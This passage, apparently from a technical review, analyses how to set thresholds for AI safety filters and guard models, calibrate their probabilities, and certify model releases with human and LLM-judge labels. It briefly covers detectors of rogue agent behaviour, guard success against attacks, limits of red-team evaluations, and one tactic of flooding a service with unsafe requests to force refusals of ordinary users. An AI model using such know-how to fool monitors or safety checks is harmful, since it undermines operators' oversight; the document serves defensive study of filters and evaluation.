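When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is 999, and the ratio is that large only when the score exceeds 4.45. The table compares this threshold with three alternatives, and its last column gives the total loss when a miss is as bad as 70 false alarms.

| Rule | Threshold | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms | Total errors | Cost at λ = 70 |
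|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| Fewest total errors | 4.45 | 7 | 4 | 997 | 69,500 |
| False-alarm limit of 1% | 2.33 | 372 | 9,990 | 10,618 | 53,900 |
| Fewest errors if classes were balanced | 1 | 841 | 158,500 | 158,700 | 169,600 |

The rule that makes the fewest errors catches 7 of every 1,000 unsafe outputs. A supporter of error limits would see this as proof that classification fails when unsafe outputs are rare.

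Defenders of minimising expected cost reply that the rule did what the operator asked. Weighting both errors equally means that letting a weapon recipe through is no worse than refusing somebody a poem, and an operator who believes that should flag almost nothing. Catching 365 more unsafe outputs at the 1% limit takes nearly 10,000 more false alarms, or about 27 for each extra detection. An operator who finds that trade worthwhile doesn't hold the equal weights that produced the threshold of 4.45, and should state the real ones. At λ = 70, the threshold that minimises expected cost is 2.33.

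This reply seems right, but it requires the operator to say how bad each kind of error is, and people who build filters often don't.

### Prices hidden in default thresholds

Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. He proves that an operator can get the effect of a different threshold by keeping 0.5 and changing the number of safe training examples. For example, keeping only one in 70 of them has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1 in 71, at least if the algorithm learns the probabilities correctly.

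Developers of guard models often make this kind of change without intending to alter how the guard weighs misses against false alarms. They train on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, partly because a model learns little about a class with few examples. In the million-output example, there are 999 safe outputs for every unsafe one. Balancing the classes means keeping one safe example in 999, so a guard that uses the default threshold of 0.5 will flag outputs as if a miss were as bad as 999 false alarms. The bottom row of the table shows this case, which produces 158,500 false alarms.

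*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 to compare guard models across benchmarks. It explains that tuning the threshold well requires knowing the proportion of unsafe text in real use, which is often unknown. This is a fair reason to use a common threshold in a comparison, but a weaker reason to deploy a filter at 0.5, because the default amounts to a guess about how common unsafe text is and how serious misses are relative to false alarms.

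Another common choice is the threshold that maximises the Youden index:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate

When he introduced the index in 1950, Youden wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the relative sizes of the groups. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the errors count equally only when prevalence is 50%. The index gives equal weight to the two rates, and a single miss moves the miss rate far more when unsafe cases are few. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising cost with

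λ = (1 − π) / π

A miss counts as much as three false alarms when prevalence is 25%, but only a third as much as one false alarm when prevalence is 75%. Smits doubts that a cancer specialist would judge a missed lung tumour differently in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men.

For the bell curves, J is highest at a threshold of 1, whatever the prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, choosing this threshold again means treating one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use J to choose a threshold for guard models and call it optimal. They compare it with a "pessimistic" threshold, low enough to catch every harmful example in their evaluation set. Either threshold might suit some operator, but both are chosen without judging how bad each type of error is.

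Smits doesn't reject the index altogether. A health service that screens for a rare disease may reasonably accept many false alarms if each one only sends a person to a doctor. Similar reasoning could justify many false alarms from a filter that sends flagged outputs to a quick automated check, but they would be harder to justify if the filter refused the user outright.

### What labelled examples of both kinds provide

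An ordinary significance test requires only the distribution of the data under the null hypothesis. A safety filter could work the same way, by modelling safe text and flagging anything unusual. Such a filter might flag a harmless sonnet in Middle English and miss instructions for making a poison that are written like a cake recipe. A classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples can learn which differences matter for safety, so it can better approximate the likelihood ratio, which depends on both classes.

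This is a strong argument for using a classifier's score, but it doesn't favour one way of setting the threshold over another. The umbrella algorithm also trains its detector on both classes.

Labelled examples of both kinds also let an operator compare candidate filters. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave the same items, about 1,400 from seven safety benchmarks, to six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. About half the items were harmful. (Four dedicated guard models judged the items from six of the benchmarks.) The models made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu combines the two rates into an expected cost per item:

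cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + λπ × miss rate

Which model has the lowest expected loss depends on both π and λ. Qwen2.5-32B, with a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, is best when the two kinds of error have equal weight and harmful content is common. Hu finds that OLMo, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful.

That last result needs the same caution as the threshold of 4.45. At 5% prevalence, if a miss and a false alarm count equally, the expected cost per item is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, but only 0.05 for flagging nothing. If a miss is as bad as 70 false alarms, the cost is 0.48 for Qwen, 1.99 for OLMo and 3.50 for no filter. An operator who compares filters by expected cost should include the option of having no filter, and should decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm before looking at the ranking.

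Hu's comparison also tests each model at its default threshold. A model that loses there might win at another threshold, and Hu has released the confidence scores, which would let others check. Supporters of error limits can also use such data by setting every candidate to the same false-alarm rate and choosing the one with the highest detection rate. Using a cost has the advantage that filters with different false-alarm rates can be compared on one scale.

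### Probabilities an operator can act on

The cost rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. Among outputs that a guard rates 20% likely to be unsafe, about 20% should turn out to be unsafe. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 13 and 37 percentage points.

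A simple correction called temperature scaling removes much of this. It divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a constant (the temperature) and converts the result back into a probability. Hu fitted the constant for each model on half of the labelled items and tested it on the other half. The constants ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With a temperature of 9, a stated probability of 99% becomes about 62%. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

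Temperature scaling does not change the order of the outputs or which of them are above 0.5, so Hu's false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same. It also would not help someone who sets a threshold to meet an error limit. But it matters a great deal for the cost rule. If an operator applied the 1.4% threshold to Llama's uncorrected probabilities, a text just under it would pass, even though its corrected probability is about 38%.

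The probabilities also have to match the prevalence where the filter is used. Elkan gives a formula for moving from one prevalence to another, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of unsafe in new setting) / (odds of unsafe in old setting)

Suppose a guard that is well calibrated on balanced data rates an output 90% likely to be unsafe, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.1% of outputs are unsafe, the odds fall to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. With λ = 70, the operator should let that output pass, and should flag an output only if this guard rates it at least about 93% likely to be unsafe. The formula assumes that only the prevalence of unsafe outputs differs from the balanced data, and that the safe and unsafe outputs are otherwise of the same kinds.

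An operator who distrusts a classifier's probabilities can still minimise cost by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest measured cost. Elkan recommends this approach for naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier whose probabilities tend to be too extreme but still rank cases correctly. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a tool for the search. However, each threshold suits only one set of error costs, so an operator who wants to assign different costs to errors about insults and errors about nerve agents would have to repeat the search for each.

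Good probabilities also help in choosing among more than two options, which a single limit on false alarms does not. Suppose blocking a safe output costs 1, missing an unsafe one costs 70, and asking a reviewer, who is always right, costs 0.3. If the probability that an output is unsafe is below 0.4%, passing it has the lowest expected cost. Above 70%, blocking does, and in between, review does.

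### Guard models built for good probabilities

Two guard models from 2026 aim for better probabilities from the start. LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, uses a comparison instead of the usual one-word verdict. It hides some of the words in the text and has a language model fill them in twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. If the actual words are more probable under the "unsafe" assumption, the guard flags the text. The difference between the two log-probabilities estimates the log-likelihood ratio, which converts directly into a probability if both classes are equally common.

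Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75 percentage points, the lowest of the 13 guards tested. The largest Qwen3Guard model's was 13.84, but it was slightly better at ranking unsafe text above safe text, averaged over the six datasets that contain both classes. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard also ranked better, but its F1 score at the 0.5 threshold was 68.9, against LLaDA-Guard's 77.6. Much of that F1 advantage probably arises because 0.5 is a sensible threshold for LLaDA-Guard's probabilities. An operator who tuned the threshold might do as well with Qwen3Guard.

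One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts, some with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of these prompts, and its calibration error rose to 15.1 points, about twice that of Llama Guard 3. An ordinary chatbot's traffic is mostly harmless, so this result may be a better guide to performance in deployment than the average across all seven, although few real users write prompts that look so much like dangerous ones.

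*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals with answers that the chatbot is still writing. After ten tokens, the same opening can lead to a refusal or to a dangerous answer, so a label of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide the uncertainty. The researchers have the chatbot complete each opening 16 times, have another model judge each completion, and train the guard to predict the share judged unsafe. If 4 of the 16 are judged unsafe, the guard should predict 25%.

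ProbGuard cut the average Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted and target probabilities, by 79.6% compared with the best alternative. Calibration error fell by 71.9%. The comparison favours ProbGuard somewhat, because it was trained and tested on targets from the same procedure, while many of its rivals were trained to judge finished texts. Estimating each target from sixteen samples is also coarse for a cost rule with a threshold near 1%, since a target can't fall between 0 and 6.25%.

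When Huang and colleagues test ProbGuard and rival guards at stopping attacks, they choose each guard's threshold to maximise the F1 score on validation data. ProbGuard's probabilities could support a rule based on the costs of errors, but maximising F1 didn't require the researchers to state those costs. With ProbGuard's threshold set this way, on average fewer than 1% of attacks on one chatbot succeeded after the guard had seen ten tokens. All the prompts in those tests were harmful, so the results don't show how many ordinary conversations the guard would interrupt.

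### Every limit implies a price

The 1% limit and the cost rule with λ = 70 lead to the same threshold in the million-output example. This is no coincidence. Turning the cost rule around gives the price at which any threshold t is the cheapest:

λ = (1 − π) / (π × L(t))

At a threshold of 2.33 the likelihood ratio is about 14.2, and 999 divided by 14.2 is about 70. An operator who sets a 1% limit on this detector therefore makes the same decisions as one who thinks a miss is about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. The same conversion works for any score that rises with the likelihood ratio.

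Supporters of minimising expected cost can use this ratio to challenge the operator's false-alarm limit. If a miss seems much worse than 70 false alarms, given the harms in question, then the limit is far too low. The ratio implied by a limit also changes with the detector. If the unsafe scores were centred at 4 instead of 2, the same 1% limit would imply that a miss is as bad as about 270 false alarms, even though nobody's view of the harm had changed.

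Although error costs and limits on error rates can lead to the same classifier, one may be easier to set than the other. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) favours limits as the easier choice, especially when there are more than two classes.

Assigning costs to errors also doesn't guarantee anything about either error rate. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review, notes that even adjusting the costs until the observed error equals the limit provides no such guarantee. Anyone who has promised to stay within a limit still needs a safety margin.

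### When unsafe outputs become more common

The two approaches respond differently to a change in prevalence. Suppose unsafe outputs in the example become ten times as common, so that 10,000 in a million are unsafe, and a miss is still as bad as 70 false alarms. An output with a given score is now more likely to be unsafe, so the cost rule lowers its threshold from 2.33 to 1.17, while the threshold set by the false-alarm limit stays the same.

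| Rule at 1% prevalence | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Outputs flagged | Cost at λ = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | 1.17 | 80% | 12% | 127,000 | 262,000 |
| False-alarm limit of 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 1% | 13,600 | 449,000 |

Given the costs the operator assigns to errors, keeping the limit now makes the expected cost about 70% higher than necessary. The cost per miss implied by the limit has fallen from 70 to 7, so an operator who keeps it is acting as if each miss were a tenth as harmful as before, even though misses have become more frequent.

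Moving the threshold is the better response if the increase is real, the operator can measure it, and each false alarm does about the same harm however many there are. These conditions could hold during a wave of attacks if the filter's flags only trigger a second automated check. The extra 110,000 or so false alarms then use computing time, and the filter catches more than twice as many attacks.

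Keeping the threshold constant makes more sense if flags go to a fixed number of human reviewers, who can't suddenly read twelve times as many. It also makes more sense if the operator has promised users that the filter will refuse at most 1% of harmless requests. Under the cost rule, a person asking an innocent question becomes twelve times as likely to be refused because other people have started misbehaving. An attacker could exploit the rule by flooding the service with unsafe requests until it began refusing ordinary customers.

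Overestimating prevalence also raises the cost more than underestimating it. An operator who fails to notice the rise to 1% will keep the threshold at 2.33 and do no worse than with the limit. An operator who believes that prevalence is 1% when it is 0.1% will use a threshold of 1.17 and incur a cost of about 135,000, nearly twice the cost of having no filter.

Xia and colleagues studied posts about strikes from a Chinese platform where censors had deleted an unknown number of relevant ones, so nobody could know the true share. If the deletions changed only how common each class is, they should move the error-minimising threshold but not a threshold set by a limit on one type of error.

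The test used 4,579 labelled posts, of which 774 concerned real strikes. In one set of runs, strike posts were as common in the training data as in the test data. In another, they were half as common, to imitate censorship. The limit here was 20% on misses, with a violation probability of 30%.

| Logistic regression | Strike posts missed, equal shares | Strike posts missed, training share halved | Irrelevant posts flagged, equal shares | Irrelevant posts flagged, training share halved |
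|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 94.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| With a 20% limit on misses | 19.1% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 40.6% |

The wide gap between the rows exists even without distortion. It comes mostly from weighting both errors equally when only 17% of the posts concern strikes, and weighting misses more heavily would narrow it. The change along each row shows the effect of distortion. The ordinary classifier misses even more strike posts when they are scarcer in training, while the limited one stays within its limit on average.

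Elkan's formula could correct the ordinary classifier if someone knew how many posts the censors had removed. Xia and colleagues consider that number impossible to estimate, because the central government, local officials and the platform's own staff all influence which posts are removed, and their aims change over time. A chatbot operator can usually make a better estimate by labelling a random sample of its own outputs. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten unsafe outputs, so even a careful estimate could easily be wrong by half.

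## The case for testing the whole model rather than each output

Error limits and expected costs can both be used to set a threshold for individual outputs. Li and Tong argue that hypothesis tests aren't suited to individual cases, because they use many observations to draw a conclusion about a population. They would use a classifier to label a single case. A safety team following this advice would use a classifier to decide whether to flag an output, and reserve hypothesis tests for questions about a whole model, such as whether it fails too often to release.

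### Populations and single cases

Li and Tong take their main example from medicine. A researcher who wants to know whether a gene is a marker for COVID-19 measures the gene's activity in many infected and uninfected people, then draws one conclusion from all the measurements. Nobody knows the right answer in advance. A doctor diagnosing COVID-19 decides separately about each patient, and can learn from earlier patients whose diagnoses were confirmed. People call both procedures "tests", but only the researcher is testing a hypothesis.

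The paper offers five guidelines for telling the two kinds of problem apart. The table applies them to two questions a safety team might ask.

| Guideline | "Is this output unsafe?" | "Does this model fail too often to release?" |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what the instances and their features are | The instances are outputs, and the features are their words or a guard's score | The instances are outputs sampled from everything the model would write |
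| List the decisions | One for each output | One for the model |
| Look for known answers | People have labelled earlier outputs safe or unsafe | Nobody knows the model's true failure rate |
| Count the instances behind each decision | One | Hundreds or thousands |
| Ask what the question is about | A particular output | All the outputs the model would produce |

All five guidelines point to classification for the first question and to a hypothesis test for the second.

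More data can also remove the uncertainty in hypothesis testing, but not always in classification. Li and Tong imagine measuring everyone in the world. The researcher would then know for certain whether the gene's activity differs between infected and uninfected people. The doctor could still misdiagnose the next patient, because two people can have the same symptoms and lab results when only one has the disease. Similarly, a team that checked every output of a model would know the model's failure rate exactly, but a guard trained on all those outputs could still give a safe text and an unsafe one the same score.

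### Testing a sample of one

Li and Tong apply the guidelines to TUSON, a method for finding genes that drive cancer. Biologists already know some driver genes and some neutral ones. For each unstudied gene, TUSON's null hypothesis is that the gene is neutral. TUSON compares each of the gene's mutation features with the same feature in known neutral genes, which gives one p-value per feature, and then combines the p-values into one.

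The paper makes three objections to TUSON. The method makes little use of the known driver genes after selecting its features. It combines p-values as if they were independent, but the features are correlated. And each test uses a sample of one gene, so it has low power and is likely to miss real drivers. Li and Tong would instead train a classifier on both groups of genes and set its threshold to reach the desired precision.

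Like TUSON, a safety filter based on conformal p-values compares a single output's score with the scores of known safe outputs. The objection about sample size therefore applies to the filter's power, but a test on one output can still keep its false-alarm rate within the limit.

Testing each output separately can lose a lot of power. On the bell curves from the earlier sections, a test of one output with a 1% false-alarm limit detects 37% of unsafe outputs. If an operator had four independent outputs and knew they were either all safe or all unsafe, averaging their scores would raise the detection rate to about 95% at the same limit. But a chatbot's outputs don't arrive in such groups, and each one needs its own decision. Treating the task as classification doesn't help, because a classifier also judges one output at a time.

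Defenders of error limits can also reply that Neyman-Pearson classification borrows the limit from hypothesis testing without claiming to learn anything about a population. Li and Tong themselves list it, alongside cost-sensitive learning, as a way to classify when one type of error matters more than the other. They suspect that TUSON's designers chose hypothesis testing to control the share of false discoveries, and reply that a classifier can pursue that goal too. Wanting to control an error rate is therefore no reason to prefer a hypothesis test, and someone who chooses a classifier can still set an error limit.

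Their argument therefore doesn't show how to set a filter's threshold. It is more useful as a reminder that filtering individual outputs leaves a separate question about the model unanswered.

### The release test

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate, the share of its outputs that fail, is below a limit r. The null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least r, and rejecting it certifies the model. A false rejection certifies an unsafe model, so at a 5% significance level, a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The other error is holding back a model that is safe enough.

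In the simplest version, people check n randomly chosen outputs and certify the model only if none of them fails. A model with a failure rate of exactly r passes with probability (1 − r)^n, and a worse model passes less often. The test therefore needs

(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 299 for r = 1% and 2,995 for r = 0.1%, the same as the minimum calibration set sizes for those error limits.

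A test that allows no failures often rejects safe models. With 299 outputs, a model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. Even a model that fails 0.1% of the time passes only 74% of the time. The developer can allow one failure by checking 473 outputs, or two by checking 628, without raising the chance of certifying an unsafe model above 5%. With 473 outputs and one failure allowed, the 0.1% model passes 92% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of outputs and permitted failures before seeing the results, because extending the test after each failure would give an unsafe model extra chances to pass.

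A certified model may still need a filter. If just under 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, it would produce almost 10,000 unsafe outputs in a million, and the release test doesn't identify them. The developer can run the test on the model and filter together, counting only unsafe outputs that reach users. In the first section's example, 1% of outputs were unsafe and the filter caught 80% of them, so about 0.2% of outputs were unsafe and reached users. The combined system would be well within a 1% limit, while the model alone would be right at it.

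### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares these sample sizes with eight public sets of evaluation prompts. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough for a 1% limit, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a 0.1% limit. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. If a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, the developer can still say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%.

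A model that passes at the 5% level can have more than a 5% chance of being unsafe. Suppose a developer considers it equally likely that a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A run of 299 clean outputs is about 4.5 times as probable from the better model, so the chance that the developer has the worse one falls from 50% to about 18%. Kaur shows how to choose the sample size based on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, the developer needs 915 clean outputs before release. A developer testing a whole model must therefore also choose between limiting an error and minimising expected loss.

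These calculations require independent observations, and it isn't always obvious what counts as one. A language model can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model chooses words least randomly. Its estimates of the failure rate were close to zero after a few runs per prompt and stabilized only after many more. Checking one answer to each prompt can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate across many prompts, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe.

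Kaur finds this ambiguity in Anthropic's published report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one such response in five. Users' exposure depends on the share of responses that are harmful, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

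Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If a test set consists of families of ten similar prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 299 prompts count as only about 157 independent ones under a standard correction. The chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes is then more than double the intended 5%. For the same reason, Kaur counts a human attacker's campaign as one observation, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

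A campaign can still provide much more evidence than a single prompt. Suppose attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure if the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate both rates by running the same attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

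### Replacing most human checks with a judge

Checking thousands of outputs by hand is expensive. A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's outputs, can check them cheaply but makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues combine many judge labels with a few human ones:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's outputs as failures or successes. The judge labels the same outputs, which gives estimates of its detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f.
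2. The developer converts the limit r into the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit.
3. The judge labels a much larger random sample, and the developer calculates the share flagged.
4. The developer lowers the converted limit by a safety margin to get a critical value, and certifies the model if the share flagged is below it.

The conversion in step 2 adds the failures that the judge would catch to the successes that it would wrongly flag:

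r′ = d × r + f × (1 − r) = f + (d − f) × r

The margin covers chance variation in the large sample and in the estimates of d and f. At 5% significance it is

1.645 × √( r′(1 − r′)/N + r² d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ )

Here N is the number of outputs in the large sample, n₁ is the number of human-labelled failures and n₀ is the number of human-labelled successes.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes, as measured on 100 failures and 900 successes. With r = 1%, the converted limit is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.01, or 5.85%. With 10,000 judged outputs, the margin is about 1.25 percentage points, so the critical value is about 4.6%. The judge would flag about 5% of a flawless model's outputs, which is above the critical value. Allowing for chance in the judge's measured error rates, that model would pass only about 30% of the time.

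Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. The share of outputs flagged is only 0.85 percentage points higher for a model at the limit than for a flawless one, while a false-alarm rate estimated from 900 successes can easily be wrong by 0.7 points. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the critical value would rise to 5.46% and a flawless model would pass about 98% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". The developer would need more than 7,000 human-labelled successes to give a flawless model even an 80% chance of passing, and anyone who can label that many outputs could run the ordinary release test on 299 of them.

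The example also assumes more labelled failures than a random sample would probably contain. The method requires the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample from the model, and 1,000 random outputs from a model failing at the 1% limit would include only about ten failures. Finding 100 would take about 10,000 human labels. With very few failures, the formula can also make the judge look more reliable than it is. If the judge happens to catch all five failures in a sample, the estimate of d is 100%, and the formula adds no margin for uncertainty about that estimate.

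Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of a false certification to 5% plus terms that shrink with the square root of each sample size. This is weaker than the guaranteed control they describe. The theorem doesn't specify how large those terms are, and they may not be small with ten labelled failures. They acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate for very small calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest exact methods in those cases.

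### When the judge is worth using

Feng and colleagues mostly tested much higher failure rates. In simulations with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, their method kept false certifications at about 5% or less. With a good judge, it also certified acceptable models more often than a test that used only the 100 human labels. This advantage disappeared when they kept the judge's detection rate at 95% but raised its false-alarm rate to 50%. They found similar patterns for small models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and for the safety of answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot.

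One example shows how a false certification can happen. A hate-speech classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge wrongly disputed 9 of the classifier's 17 correct answers, so the estimated false-alarm rate was 53%. This raised the converted limit to 67%. In the large sample, the judge disputed about 45% of the classifier's answers, just below the critical value of about 46%, so the method certified the classifier.

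Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for the judge to help. With large samples, their test is more powerful than one using the same human labels alone only if

(d − f)² > [ r² d(1 − d)/R + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [ R(1 − R) ]

where R is the model's true failure rate. For the judge in the example, the left side is 0.72. If the limit is 25% and the model fails 15% of the time, the right side is 0.54, so the judge helps. If the limit is 1% and the model fails 0.5% of the time, the right side is about 9.8, so the judge does more harm than good. A judge with the same detection rate would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.22% to help at the 1% limit.

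Another way to use the judge is prediction-powered inference. It starts from the share of failures in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for luck:

estimate = human failure share + λ × (judge's flag rate in the large sample − judge's flag rate in the human-labelled sample)

If the judge flags fewer outputs in the human-labelled sample than in the large one, the human-labelled sample probably contains too few failures, so the formula raises the estimate. λ controls the judge's weight. The original method sets λ to 1, while a version called PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which gives a poor judge little weight.

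In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large samples even the original method gives more precise estimates than correcting for the judge's error rates, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons (about 40 to 50), the error-rate correction gave 90% intervals for a model's win rate that were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, making them almost useless. Intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

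The table compares the approaches for the same judge (d = 90%, f = 5%) and 10,000 judged outputs. Each entry is roughly the number of human labels that would give the same power without a judge, calculated from the large-sample formulas in the two papers.

| Method | 25% limit, true failure rate 15%, 100 human labels | 1% limit, true failure rate 0.5%, 1,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 1,000 |
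| Correcting for the judge's error rates | 130 | 70 |
| PPI++ | 270 | 1,070 |

At the 25% limit, PPI++ makes the human labels more than two and a half times as informative. At the 1% limit it adds almost nothing, because about 11 of every 12 outputs that the judge flags are false alarms. At that limit, correcting for the judge's error rates wastes most of the human labels, because it uses them only to measure the judge and ignores their direct evidence about the model.

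Feng and colleagues also found that versions of prediction-powered inference usually had more power than their own method. They defend their method as a way to see how a judge goes wrong and to choose a better judge. That is a good reason to measure a judge's error rates, but a developer can do so and still base the release decision on PPI++ or on human labels alone.

### Reusing a judge's error rates

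A potential advantage of correcting for a judge's error rates is that a developer could measure them on outputs from an older model, where labelled failures are plentiful, and reuse the results for every new release. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction remains unbiased when the human-labelled and judged outputs come from different sources, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased then, because it assumes both samples come from the same source.

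Collecting labels separately also lets the developer choose how many failures and successes to include. Lee and colleagues recommend using a small pilot sample to choose the mix that gives the narrowest interval. In the 1% example, the best mix of 1,000 labels would be about 14 failures and 986 successes, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. That mix would raise the critical value only from about 4.6% to 4.65%, so a flawless model would still usually fail the test.

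The assumption of constant error rates can also be badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on biology questions was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one of the two subjects examined, reusing error rates across the models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Grading exam answers differs from judging safety, but a safety judge could just as easily be worse at recognising one model's style of failure than another's.

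Small changes in the judge's false-alarm rate matter when the limit on failures is low. Suppose a developer measures the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example on an old model, but the new model writes more clearly and the judge wrongly flags only 3% of its safe outputs. If the new model fails 1.5% of the time, the judge will flag about 4.3% of its outputs. Because this is below the critical value of 4.6%, the model would pass about nine times out of ten, even though its failure rate is 1.5 times the 1% limit. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing error rates between them. This requires human labels for the new model's outputs, and a developer who samples those outputs at random can use the same labels for an ordinary release test.

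## Which error to limit, and how tightly

The filter on a model's individual outputs still needs a threshold, whatever a release test shows about the model. An operator who sets that threshold by an error limit has to choose which error to limit. If the operator limits false alarms, ordinary users know how rarely the filter will refuse them and reviewers know roughly how much work to expect, but any number of unsafe outputs may get through. Limiting misses keeps most unsafe outputs from reaching anyone, but the filter may have to block a great deal of harmless use.

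### One detector under both kinds of limit

The two bell curves from the earlier sections (safe scores centred at 0, unsafe scores at 2) are mirror images, so a strict limit on the false alarm rate raises the miss rate as much as an equally strict limit on the miss rate raises the false alarm rate. The table shows the effect on a million outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

| Limit | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
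|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at most 1% | 2.33 | 9,990 | 628 |
| False alarms at most 5% | 1.64 | 49,950 | 361 |
| Misses at most 5% | 0.36 | 361,000 | 50 |
| Misses at most 1% | −0.33 | 627,000 | 10 |

The threshold in the last row catches 618 more unsafe outputs than the one in the first row, but it also flags about 617,000 more harmless ones. It minimizes the overall harm from errors only if an operator considers a miss about 14,000 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 70 times for the first.

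A real detector can meet a limit on misses and still flag most harmless cases. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors of rogue behaviour by AI agents. One of them, StaticGuard, caught 86% of rogue cases, which would satisfy a 15% limit on misses, but it also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set and 8.9% of the cases StaticGuard flagged, so an alert gives almost no information. *StepShield* calls the detector operationally useless. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct.

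The calibration methods work for either error. Schirmer and colleagues limit misses by using only the unsafe calibration examples and choosing the least intrusive threshold that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (unsafe examples + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 unsafe examples and a 5% limit, the threshold is allowed to miss up to four of them. This guarantees that the miss rate stays within the limit on average, and a stricter version guarantees it with high probability. In tests of both versions on solutions to mathematics problems, with wrong solutions treated as unsafe, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but low limits caused many false alarms.

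The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. This rate is the share of correct solutions that are flagged, so having more correct solutions doesn't by itself raise it. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like correct work. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer examples for calibration and requires a wider margin.

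### Testing many candidates at once

Some operators cannot adjust a threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* points out that several companies that sell access to language models return only the model's words, without token probabilities. An operator who uses such a model as a guard can change its behaviour only by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each text. Each version of the prompt has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate.

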